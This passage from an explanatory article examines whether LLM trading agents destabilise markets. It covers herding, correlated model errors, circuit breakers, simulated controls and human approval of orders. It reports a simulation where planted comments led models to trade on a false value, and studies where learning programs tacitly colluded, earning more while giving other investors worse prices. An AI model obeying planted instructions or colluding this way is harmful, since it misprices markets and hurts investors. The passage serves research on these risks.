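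*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) also found calmer trading. Its models typically traded near an asset's true value and seldom produced the bubbles and crashes common among human participants. But *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) found that models varied less in their behaviour than people do.

These results are compatible, because agents can act alike without following each other. The models in the Federal Reserve experiment had private clues. Agents that all read the same headline have no such clues, and may all sell before any has seen another's trade. They can also make the same mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the wrong trade every time, though the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

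Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this kind of similarity directly. They gave seven models the same 64 market situations and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. Let σ² be the variance of what remains and ρ its average correlation between models. The variance of the average trade of N models is then

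**σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²**

The first term shrinks as more models join, because their individual differences cancel out, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of similar models would remove only about half of the variance.

More capable models were more alike, but models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. The comparison covered only 21 pairs of mostly small models, so it is weak evidence that the choice of company doesn't matter.

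Breeden's critics could argue that agents will steady markets by adding liquidity and buying when people panic, and a simulation by Ross and colleagues gives them some support. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. However, the models received an estimate of that value, which real traders don't have. When every model also read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those in a market with only random traders. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily the models follow bad instructions.

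Using a mix of AI models helps more against falling prices than against false news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents running on three different models deepened the outside crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when all the agents ran on DeepSeek. But the false headline still crashed the price in 92% of runs with 200 agents, the same share as before the models were mixed.

### Profits without an agreement

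Similar agents can also harm other investors by trading too little. Suppose two traders know that Acme is worth $10 more than the market expects, and each share they buy raises the price by a cent. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises by $6.67, and each earns about $1,111. If each bought only 250, the price would rise by $5 and each would earn $1,250. But a trader who bought 375 while the other bought 250 would earn about $1,406, so such restraint normally breaks down.

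Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple learning programs can sustain collusion. In the basic setting, two programs that couldn't communicate had access to an asset's value and used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score for each possible action and increasingly picks the best-scoring one. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending each one only after the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, while the market became less liquid and its prices less informative.

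The programs reached this result in two ways. When others did little random trading, the price showed when one program had bought too much. Both programs then traded aggressively, which cut their profits and made them less likely to overbuy again. When there was a lot of random trading, large orders sometimes lost heavily through bad luck. The programs then rarely placed large orders again, so they never learned that these were worthwhile on average.

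The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement and the paper reports none (Brown, 2025, *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*). His objection matters legally because US cartel rules generally require an agreement, but other investors get worse prices either way. A better reason for caution is that the programs used the same algorithm and settings and needed at least 20 million rounds to settle. Language-model agents don't learn that way. If they did reach the same result, an approver would have no reason to object, because an order for 250 shares looks more prudent than one for 333.

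### Halts, bands and other remedies

US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. In May 2010 the threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the flash crash did not reach. Single shares also have a price band, called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies, it extends 5% either side of the share's average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

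Wang and Saxena tested this pause and several other controls with 400 DeepSeek agents. The table shows the average deepest fall in price.

| Control | False headline | Large outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 9.2% |
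| Ten-minute freeze on agents' orders after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started after the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell with the price and the band moved down too. The freeze worked better because it responded to an unusual fall within 60 seconds. But it also had 0.6 to 2.4 false alarms an hour in calm markets, depending on the model.

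The risk of a price collapse depends heavily on what agents do when they reach their loss limits. When the agents sold at a 3% loss instead of halting, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits. Stop orders are therefore dangerous if thousands of customers choose the same trigger, even though a stop order is a sensible precaution for a single customer.

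Pauses in trading can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price the funds while some of those shares weren't trading. Breeden suggests exploring a market-wide switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch would remove agents that were buying as well as those selling, unless regulators could tell them apart.

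To do that, they would need to know which model placed each order. EU firms identify the algorithm behind a trade in their reports to regulators, but two firms can report different algorithms that both run on Claude, and a customer's own agent may not appear in the reports at all. Ross and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose the model. Disclosure would show whether agents running on similar models had sold at the same time, though it wouldn't stop a crash.

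Regulators could also limit the share of trading that depends on one model. This would reduce the damage from a fault in that model, but it would help less when several models treat a false headline as true, and it could force customers to use a worse model. It would be easier for brokers to start their customers' agents at random times. Irregular schedules prevented most of the crashes with 400 agents.

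### Would human approval dampen the feedback?

Approval could help even if customers accepted every order, because they would accept them at different times. After the false headline, the 400 DeepSeek agents tried to sell about 112,000 shares. If customers approved those sales at an even rate over an hour, about 31 shares a second would reach the market, and the formula would give a discount of only 39 cents.

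Customers may not spread their approvals so evenly. If the headline appears overnight, many will approve the sale before the market opens, and their orders will all arrive at the opening. Approval also slows the agents that would buy. Halving the number of value investors in Wang and Saxena's simulation doubled the outside crash from 9.2% to 18.4%, even without agents. Requiring approval only for sales would avoid slowing buyers, but it could trap customers in a share that is falling for good reason.

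Human approval delays the selling, and could prevent some of it if a customer recognises the headline as false, or if the price recovers and the request expires. But people read the same news as their agents, and the finance professionals in the laboratory ignored their own information more often than the models did. Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an agent takes.

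Brokers could find out by recording when each agent proposes an order, which model it uses, what news it has read, and when the customer approves, refuses or ignores the request. After a sharp fall, they could compare the proposed sales with those that went ahead:

- If the total is almost the same but the busiest minute is much quieter, approval has spread the selling out.
- If the total is also much lower, customers have prevented some of it.
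- If the busiest minute is just as busy but comes later, approval has only delayed the rush.

Customers who keep human approval on probably differ from those who switch it off, so a fair comparison would randomly assign volunteers to trade with or without it. It would also need data from several brokers, because one broker's customers may be too few to move the price. Researchers could then feed the measured delays and refusals into a simulated market. The Bank for International Settlements is building such a market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in *Project Logos* (2026), to study what leads language-model portfolio managers to make similar decisions.
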